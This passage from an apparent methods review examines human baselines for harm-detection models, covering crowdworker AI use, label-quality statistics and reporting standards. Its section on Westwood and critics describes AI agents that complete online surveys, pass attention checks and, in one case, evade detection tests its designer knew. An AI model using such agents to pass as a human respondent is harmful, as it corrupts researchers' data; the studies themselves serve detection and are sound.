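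A language model did the classifying, but its mistakes can't have hidden much ChatGPT use, because workers sent ChatGPT a message of any kind during only 1.76 percent of submissions. Use of other chatbots is more uncertain, because about three quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month and the team did not have those histories. On the other hand, weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on AI more than the average Prolific worker does.

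Although 68.4 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, 21 of the 408 accounted for 64.1 percent of the assisted submissions. Going by the published figures, even these 21 used it on only about 6 percent of their submissions. A baseline that spreads its items over hundreds of workers should therefore have a *c* close to the platform's average. A small group is riskier because one worker can raise *c* substantially. If one of the six people who labelled most of the TikTok comments for Hakimi and colleagues had copied every answer from a chatbot, *c* would have been about 17 percent.

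Researchers approved 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions for payment, almost the same rate as for the others. They also approved all 60 assisted submissions for which the team could confirm that the instructions had prohibited AI. A filter based on approval rates would therefore not exclude these workers.

Xu and Malkin found higher rates in their survey, which had several open-ended questions. They recruited 250 people in July and August 2025 and recorded copying, pasting and keystrokes. They suspected AI use mainly when someone repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted to using AI. On the basic version of the survey, they suspected 4 of 50 Prolific participants (8 percent) and 41 of 49 Mechanical Turk participants (83.7 percent). The Prolific sample is small, so the true rate there could plausibly be about 2 to 19 percent. These rates also count people rather than submissions,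 and a survey that asks for writing gives people more reason to use AI.

The team also tried to reduce AI use. They asked 50 other Prolific participants to agree not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it, but the difference between four suspected users and none could easily be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting. They estimated that at least 27.5 percent of participants there may still have used AI, and 29.4 percent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Xu and Malkin recommend asking people not to use AI but advise against disabling copy and paste.

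*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers they believed AI had written. This is the share of researchers who had ever noticed such answers, so it is weak evidence of how many workers use AI. The share who received such answers may be higher, because some researchers never checked. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

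Of the 44, 28 cited an AI-like writing style and 28 cited unusually fast completion, the two signs mentioned most often. Speed is a doubtful sign of AI use. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Westwood and the critics

Software agents that complete a whole study on their own pose a different problem from people who consult a chatbot. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built such an agent and described it in a 2025 paper, calling the threat to online surveys potentially existential. In the abstract, which the DC Sociological Society reprinted in *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood writes that researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response". Sehgal and colleagues report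 that Westwood and Frederick projected in a later paper that a 4.4 percent rate of AI assistance could inflate one survey result by 2.3 percentage points.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that this work does not distinguish between three cases: people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that maintain a platform account without human involvement. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second, and that platforms such as Prolific track identities and behaviour over time. They also criticize Westwood for withholding the agent's code. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their letter. One of the letter's five authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

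The same two people took part in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study that Prolific funded. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Earlier, the tool had identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of 124 completed by people. Westwood pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said outsiders couldn't verify the results because the company had not released the tool.

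The flagged responses were mostly poor, so the team thinks they came from older scripted bots. Three chatbots that the team ran on the survey did better than people on nearly all the quality measures. This supports Westwood's point that good answers no longer show that a person gave them, though the study found few agents in use.

An independent study from October 2026, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and, as a negative control, on 211 people who took the survey in person. More than 16 percent of these people failed some tests, which would have looked like widespread AI use if the team had tried those tests only online. The team kept five tests that nearly all the people passed and many agents failed.

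Of the people tested in person, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five tests. The rate was 6.0 percent on Prolific, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 41.0 percent in the Mechanical Turk sample. One agent, whose designer knew exactly what the tests were, went undetected in every survey it completed. But it cost $6.23 per survey to run, and participants earned only $1. None of the five tests relies on AI being less capable than people, whereas a negative control does when researchers use it to detect AI. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues warn that their tests may not detect people who supplement their own answers with AI.

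A video check gave similar results. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) report in *Generative Gap Filling* that Celebi, Exley and colleagues compared online participants with 240 runs by AI agents, and found that 98 percent of the Prolific respondents passed the check but only 17 percent of the agents did. Even so, failing it would be weak evidence against an individual. If 1 in 100 participants were an agent, 83 agents and about 198 people would fail in a sample of 10,000.

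The main estimates measure different things.

| Study | What it counts | Prolific and similar platforms | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% | Not studied |
| Xu and Malkin | People suspected of using AI for written answers | 8% | 84% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | People or agents failing any of five tests | 6–20% | 41% |
| Prolific's study | Responses that its tool flagged | Under 1% | About 16% |

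Westwood was right that AI agents can pass ordinary attention checks, but as critics point out, this doesn't show how many agents take part in studies. The evidence from Prolific so far suggests that few do, and some of it now comes from people without ties to the company. The high rates on Mechanical Turk still matter for baselines that researchers collected there after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

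### Detecting AI use in yes-or-no labels

Most of this evidence comes from surveys, many with written answers. A worker who labels comments as harmful or harmless writes no text whose style a researcher or detector could examine, and Prolific's detector for AI-written answers covers only open-ended questions. Workers can also use AI for tasks like labeling. Of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 52.6 percent involved choices, ratings or other bounded answers.

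Researchers can look for patterns in the labels instead. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, measure whether workers agree with each other about anything that a model's answers don't already explain. The researcher first has a model label the comments, then groups the comments by the model's answer. Within each group, a worker's score is

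score = agreement with another worker on the same comment − agreement on two different comments

Suppose a model calls 100 comments harmless, but a typical worker flags 20 of them. A second worker who reads carefully also flags 20, including 12 of the same ones, so the two workers agree on 84 comments. If their answers were paired at random across different comments, they would agree 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68 percent of the time. The second worker's score is the difference, 0.84 − 0.68 = 0.16. A worker who copied the model would flag nothing and would agree with the typical worker 80 percent of the time, whether the answers were paired by comment or at random, for a score of 0. Plain agreement would hardly separate the careful worker, at 84 percent, from the one who copied, at 80 percent.

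The team tested this on 3,459 social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic. They replaced some workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The method's AUC for telling cheaters from the original workers was 0.85 for hatefulness, 0.94 for offensiveness and 0.91 for toxicity. Dawid and Skene's method scored 0.81, 0.89 and 0.85, and plain agreement scored 0.66, 0.80 and 0.60.

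The method worked reliably when the researcher's labels came from the same model the cheaters had copied, but often less well with a different one. It is also too imprecise for accusing individuals. If the scores follow normal curves, an AUC of 0.91 means that a cut-off flagging 60 percent of cheaters would also flag 5 percent of honest workers. If 1 worker in 100 cheated, only about one in nine of those flagged would be a cheater.

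The baseline score can sometimes limit how much AI use is plausible. Arbel and Hoffman hid a clause in each of three real contracts and asked 465 Prolific participants a multiple-choice question about what it said. Participants were right 55 percent of the time and language models 88 percent. An AI detector classified all the participants' optional comments as human, but that is not evidence that people chose the answers themselves. The hardest contract is more informative, because participants scored only 32.2 percent on it while the leading models scored above 90. Even if everyone who didn't use AI guessed among the four options, answers copied from a model with 90 percent accuracy could make up no more than about (32.2 − 25) / (90 − 25) = 11 percent of the total. For a chatbot with 70 percent accuracy, the limit would be 16 percent. When workers score almost as well as the model, this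 calculation rules out very little, since skilled reading and heavy AI use could produce the same score.

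## What non-expert accuracy lets one conclude about a model

Even when every answer comes from a person, a crowd's score supports some conclusions about a model much better than others. A reader might conclude from the score that the text contains enough information for the task, that a model can take over the workers' job, that a model is good enough to use, or that no model could do much better. Each conclusion depends on a different assumption.

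### Whether the text contains enough information

If people do well above chance using only the text, the text must contain some useful information. They don't have to be experts or typical of any population, because one successful group is enough. So even a small study with volunteers can be valuable when the harm is subtle enough that a skeptic might doubt there is anything to detect.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, studied whether people can tell from the start of a polite discussion that it will turn hostile. They collected 1,270 discussions between Wikipedia editors and paired them. Both discussions in a pair began politely on the same page, but one later ended in a personal attack by one of its first two participants. For 100 of the pairs, volunteers from outside the research team read only each discussion's first comment and reply, then guessed which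 discussion would end in an attack. The majority vote of three volunteers was right 72 percent of the time. Coin flips would do that well less than once in 100,000 attempts. With only 100 pairs, the volunteers' true accuracy could plausibly be from 63 to 80 percent.

The conclusion assumes that the volunteers relied on the wording of the comments and not on a pattern created by how the researchers chose them. If most of the hostile discussions had been about politics, for instance, volunteers could have scored well by guessing from the topic. The researchers made this unlikely by pairing discussions from the same page, as close together in time as possible. The wording also differed in ways a reader could notice. Discussions that opened with direct questions, or with a sentence beginning with "you", turned hostile more often. Those that opened with a greeting, thanks or cautious phrases such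 as "it seems" stayed civil more often.

However, choosing between two discussions is easier than judging one. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, 72 percent accuracy on pairs corresponds to a d′ of √2 × z(0.72) = 0.82. Someone with that d′ and a neutral threshold would judge single discussions with a balanced accuracy of Φ(0.41), or 66 percent. If one discussion in 100 turned hostile, only about 2 percent of that person's warnings would be correct. The volunteers' result shows that the first exchange contains some warning signs, but not that anyone could use them to predict hostility reliably.

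A crowd's failure at a task also doesn't show that the task can't be done, because other people can still do it well. Recognizing AI-written text is an example. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked freelancers whether a person or OpenAI's GPT-4o had written each of 60 articles. Four freelancers who had rarely or never used chatbots for writing flagged 57 percent of the AI-written articles and about 52 percent of the human-written ones, barely better than guessing. A researcher who had tested only these four might have concluded that the articles contained no clues to who wrote them.

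Five people who often used chatbots for writing caught 93 percent of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged 3 to 4 percent of the human-written ones. Less experienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experienced ones knew which words chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". A crowd that can't tell condescension from disagreement may also be missing clues that other readers would notice.

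### How recruitment changes the score

Russell and colleagues selected their five experts for accuracy, although the title of that study suggests that experience with ChatGPT is enough. One of the five had done very well in the original group. To find the others, the team recruited ten people who frequently used chatbots and had worked as writers or editors. Five of the ten failed a trial with five difficult articles, and another failed to reach 90 percent on the full set of 60, so only four qualified.

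The experts' scores on the first 60 articles are somewhat inflated, because the team used those articles to select them. But on 240 new articles, their majority vote was wrong only once. One of the five did much worse than the rest on articles from a newer OpenAI model, o1-pro. This person caught 17 percent of them, and caught none after the team prompted the model to sound more human. A majority vote can stay accurate even when one voter fails completely, so a baseline should also report individual scores.

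*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, November 2026) shows, on a different language task, how much a "human" score can depend on where the people come from. The study compared 73 people and more than 40 model configurations on Reddit comments containing "they" or one of its forms. The task was to say whether the pronoun meant several people, one specific person or nobody in particular, as in "any expert worth their salt". Each person judged 48 comments, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

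| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 41 crowdworkers who reported expertise in English language | 68.5% |
| 25 crowdworkers who did not | 69.0% |
| 7 local linguistics students | 80.8% |
| Majority vote of the 41 crowdworkers and 7 students | 86.2% |
| Best model (Kimi K3, with web search) | 94.5% |
| Best person (one of the 7 students) | 95.7% |

A model with 75 percent accuracy would have scored above the average crowdworker and below the average student. The crowdworkers' self-reported expertise made almost no difference. Hartmann suspects that Prolific's category "English language" didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. The students did better even though nearly all had learned English as a second language, while the crowdworkers were native speakers. With only seven students, the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.104), so its size is uncertain.

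Neither study concerns harmful language, but both suggest that researchers should test people's skill on trial items rather than rely on self-reports. They also show why "human performance" means little unless researchers specify whose performance they measured.

### Whether a model can replace the workers

The case for replacing workers with a model is strong when the model is more accurate, faster and cheaper. The best model in the pronoun study beat even the majority vote of 48 people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* compared majority votes of Prolific workers with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on 952 questions about knowledge, long texts and deception. The model answered 68.9 percent correctly, and the workers' majority votes were correct on 49.9 percent.

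Workers could still be useful alongside the model if they notice what it misses. They were right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, so someone who always knew whose answer to trust could have reached about 78 percent accuracy. But the best practical rule, which chose between them by how confident each was, reached only 69.3 percent, 0.4 percentage points more than the model alone. On the deception questions, the model's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance.

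Those questions matter most for subtle harm, and the workers did relatively well on some of them. On one set of 60, called Hidden Agenda, they scored 83.3 percent and the model 81.7 percent, but a difference of one question doesn't show that people are better. The workers more often recognized attempts to manipulate people, while the model more often recognized technical threats. A company that replaced its workers with this model might therefore keep the same accuracy but consistently miss more of the manipulation.

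Asking people to check the model's answers may not solve this. On questions where the model was unsure, the team showed some workers the model's two most likely answers, with explanations. Workers' accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly but by only 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

The case for replacing workers with models also assumes that workers contribute only answers that match the reference labels. In the pronoun study, the instructions said to treat "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but another part suggested the opposite. The models tended to follow the explicit rule, while many people didn't and had their answers counted as mistakes. Their written comments led Hartmann to notice the inconsistency and revise the categories. Accepting these answers would have raised the average accuracy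 of the 20 best-performing people only from 78.5 to 79.7 percent, so the problem would have been hard to notice from accuracy alone.

Similarly, the human labels in Berlin and Swanda's study revealed that a new harassment definition missed defamatory requests. A team can therefore have good reasons to use a model for most of the labelling and still have people label a sample and explain their answers.

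Estimates of what a model would save also depend on which annotators are counted. In the pronoun study, 100 answers cost $41 from crowdworkers and $69 from students. For one analysis, Hartmann kept only the more accurate half of those who passed the attention checks, which left 18 of the 41 crowdworkers and two of the seven students. Counting only the people kept, 100 answers cost $93 from crowdworkers and about $241 from students. Students seem cheaper only if the selection is applied to the crowdworkers alone.

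### Whether the model is good enough to use

If an organization is satisfied with its crowdworkers, and a model misses no more harmful comments and wrongly flags no more harmless ones, the model should be good enough too. This holds whatever the two kinds of error cost, as long as the model's mistakes are no more serious than the workers'. The comparison is harder when the model makes fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. The answer then depends on

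total cost = missed harmful comments × cost of a miss + wrongly flagged comments × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a support forum for new parents wants to hold demeaning replies for a moderator to review. Of 1,000 replies, 100 are demeaning. The crowd has a sensitivity and specificity of 85 percent, while the model has a sensitivity of 55 percent and a specificity of 97 percent. Each false alarm takes a moderator a minute to review. The staff decide that letting a demeaning reply reach a struggling parent is as bad as ten false alarms.

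| | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Cost if a miss counts as 10 | Cost if a miss counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 15 | 135 | 85.0% | 285 | 150 |
| Model | 45 | 27 | 92.8% | 477 | 72 |

The model is almost 8 points more accurate but much worse for this purpose, because it misses three times as many demeaning replies. If the forum deleted flagged replies automatically, a false alarm would remove an innocent person's reply. The staff might then consider false alarms as bad as missed demeaning replies, which would make the model the better choice.

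The crowd makes 108 more false alarms than the model and 30 fewer misses, so the two are equally good when a miss is as bad as 108 / 30 = 3.6 false alarms. In general, this break-even point is

(1 − prevalence) / prevalence × difference in specificity / difference in sensitivity

If only 1 percent of replies were demeaning, a miss would have to be about 40 times as bad as a false alarm for the crowd to be the better choice. A conclusion that holds on a balanced test set may therefore be wrong on an ordinary forum, even if each kind of error is considered just as bad in both settings.

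The usual measures, plain and balanced accuracy, also implicitly weight misses against false alarms, and neither weighting is right for every purpose. Plain accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally. Balanced accuracy counts a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm when there are 100 harmful and 900 harmless replies, and 99 times as heavily when there are 10 harmful and 990 harmless ones.

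A model that does worse than the crowd in such a comparison may only need a different threshold. The crowd's d′ is 2.07 and the model's is 2.01, so they distinguish demeaning replies from harmless ones almost equally well. If the model produced a score for each reply, the forum could lower the threshold until the model caught 85 percent of the demeaning replies. Signal detection theory predicts that it would then wrongly flag about 149 harmless ones, for a total penalty of 299. The model would be far more useful to the forum, although its accuracy would fall from 93 to 84 percent.

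The crowd's score also can't show whether either option is worth using. With no filter, the 100 demeaning replies would cost the forum 1,000, so even the model with its original threshold would be much better than nothing. But a model that outperformed a very poor crowd, such as the workers who called nearly every entry sexist, might still be useless.

The pronoun study shows how the mix of items affects how accurate people and models appear. Hartmann estimated accuracy using the frequencies of the three meanings in an earlier sample of 1,116 uses, where plural was by far the most common. The accuracy of the best-performing people rose from 78.5 to 92.3 percent, and that of the best model from 94.5 to 98.6 percent. These scores are high largely because plural uses are common and easy. The model did worst on the rare uses of "they" for one specific person, which would matter most to someone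 studying that use.

### Whether human accuracy is an upper limit

Human accuracy arguably limits how high a model can score. People assign the reference labels and sometimes make mistakes, so even a perfect model would sometimes disagree with the labels. If 10 percent of the labels were wrong at random, a model that was always right would score only 90 percent.

But this limit depends on the quality of the labels, not on the skill of the crowd. A worker who was actually right 80 percent of the time would score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent against the same labels, 16 points below the limit. A model could even exceed 90 percent if the label errors followed a pattern that it had learned, for example by training on the same crowd's answers.

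The pronoun study shows that neither a crowd's accuracy nor the agreement between experts limits how accurate a model can be. The best model scored 8 points above the crowd's majority vote. Hartmann and a colleague with linguistic expertise had labelled the comments independently with a kappa of 0.83, which means they agreed on about 89 percent of the comments if the three categories were equally common. The model matched the final labels more often than the two experts matched each other.

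Some tasks have an accuracy limit below 100 percent because the text doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. A tense discussion on Wikipedia may stay civil because someone apologizes later, and nobody can know that from the first two comments. Zhang and colleagues found such cases among the discussions that both people and classifiers got wrong. A classifier based on politeness and similar features was right on 80 percent of the pairs of discussions that the volunteers got right. Its overall accuracy implies that it was right on only about 4 to 7 of the 28 pairs that the volunteers got wrong. This suggests that some openings mislead both people and classifiers.

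Even so, the volunteers' 72 percent is, if anything, a lower bound on the accuracy that can be achieved, not an upper limit. The best classifier in the 2018 study reached 64.9 percent, but it was simple, using 52 features of the first exchange. Experienced Wikipedia moderators or a modern language model might detect patterns that the volunteers missed, but the study tested neither. In the study of AI-written text, the inexperienced readers' score was not an upper limit either, since other people could do the task almost perfectly.

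### How evaluations report human baselines

Many evaluations include no human baseline. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. They recorded a human baseline in 146 cases and none in 305 (slightly more cases than papers). Only 16 percent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review recorded only whether a baseline was present, so it can't show how many of the baselines were good.

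Researchers sometimes report a human baseline without saying how many people took part or how much they differed from one another, as Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) point out in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*. One claim that a classifier had surpassed people at recognizing images was based on a single person.

Cowley and colleagues recommend three principles for comparing people with models:

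- Researchers should design the test so that irrelevant differences, such as people's limited memory, don't favour either side.
- They should give people and models the same items where possible, or at least items of similar difficulty.
- They should follow good practice from psychology, which includes running pilot studies, using attention checks and easy items with clear answers, and reporting patterns of false positives and false negatives.

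They also advise against using members of the research team as participants, because they have their own systematic ideas about how to do the task. Several studies in earlier sections did use team members, including the trial of chatbot requests, where the expert was one of the paper's authors.

Researchers should report accuracy separately for different kinds of item, because an overall average would have hidden the classifier's main weakness in one experiment. In that experiment, 134 Mechanical Turk workers and an image classifier sorted unfamiliar computer-generated objects into classes. On difficult objects from classes with five examples each, the classifier scored 79.6 percent and the workers 71.9 percent. On difficult objects from a class with only one example, the classifier scored 36.7 percent and the workers 70.4 percent.

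*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most detailed requirements for reporting human baselines. It covers tests of whether models can provide information that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, where overestimating or underestimating a model could be dangerous. Under this standard, developers who include a human baseline should state how many people took part, what qualified them and how they were recruited. Developers should give the results with a measure of uncertainty and disclose any differences between the human test and the model's. They should also report how much time participants had, what tools participants could use and what motivated them to do well.

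McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly motivated human baseline group can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because the model's score seems higher by comparison. In harm detection, such a group would make a model look like a better moderator than it is.

STREAM also allows developers to omit the baseline if they explain why it would be impractical or uninformative, for example because earlier models already far exceed experts. They must then offer another way to interpret the score, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts. The same requirement would make sense for harm detection.

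### What a harm-detection baseline should report

These standards cover most of what a reader needs to know about the people and the test. However, STREAM's criteria for human baselines don't include separate error rates, and neither STREAM nor Cowley and colleagues include the number of harmless screening items. The studies in earlier sections show that both details can change the conclusion, so a report on a harm-detection baseline should include at least the following.

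| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of people, recruitment, relevant background and how the team checked it | Different groups can score very differently, and people's own claims of expertise may mean little |
| Numbers of harmful and harmless screening items, and the pass mark for each | Lopsided screening can select cautious or suspicious workers instead of skilled ones |
| Number of people excluded at each step, and results with and without them | Strict exclusions can raise the score or remove people who sincerely disagree |
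| Source and prevalence of the test items, and how the team chose the harmless ones | Easy harmless items make specificity look better than it is |
| Who set the reference labels, under what instructions, and how often they agreed | A score against experts' labels means something different from a score against the targeted group's |
| Sensitivity and specificity with uncertainty, for single workers and for combined answers | Equal accuracy can hide opposite errors, and a group usually scores higher than one person |
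| Context, time, pay and rules on AI use, and any differences from the model's test | People may have had less information than the model, or help from another one |

Such a report can be short, as in this invented example: "We recruited 120 people on Prolific and prohibited AI use. We screened them on ten harmful and ten harmless comments, and 84 got at least seven of each right. On 300 new harmful comments and 300 new harmless ones, labelled by five members of the targeted group, these 84 averaged 71 percent sensitivity (95 percent interval 66 to 76) and 83 percent specificity (79 to 87). All 120 averaged 67 percent sensitivity and 74 percent specificity."

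Screening mainly removed people who flagged too much, since it raised specificity by 9 points but sensitivity by only 4. A model with 80 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity would have a balanced accuracy of 75 percent, slightly below the screened group's 77 and above the full group's 70.5. A reader could use the two error rates to calculate whether the model or either group would be better for a particular forum, given how common harm is there and how much each kind of mistake matters.
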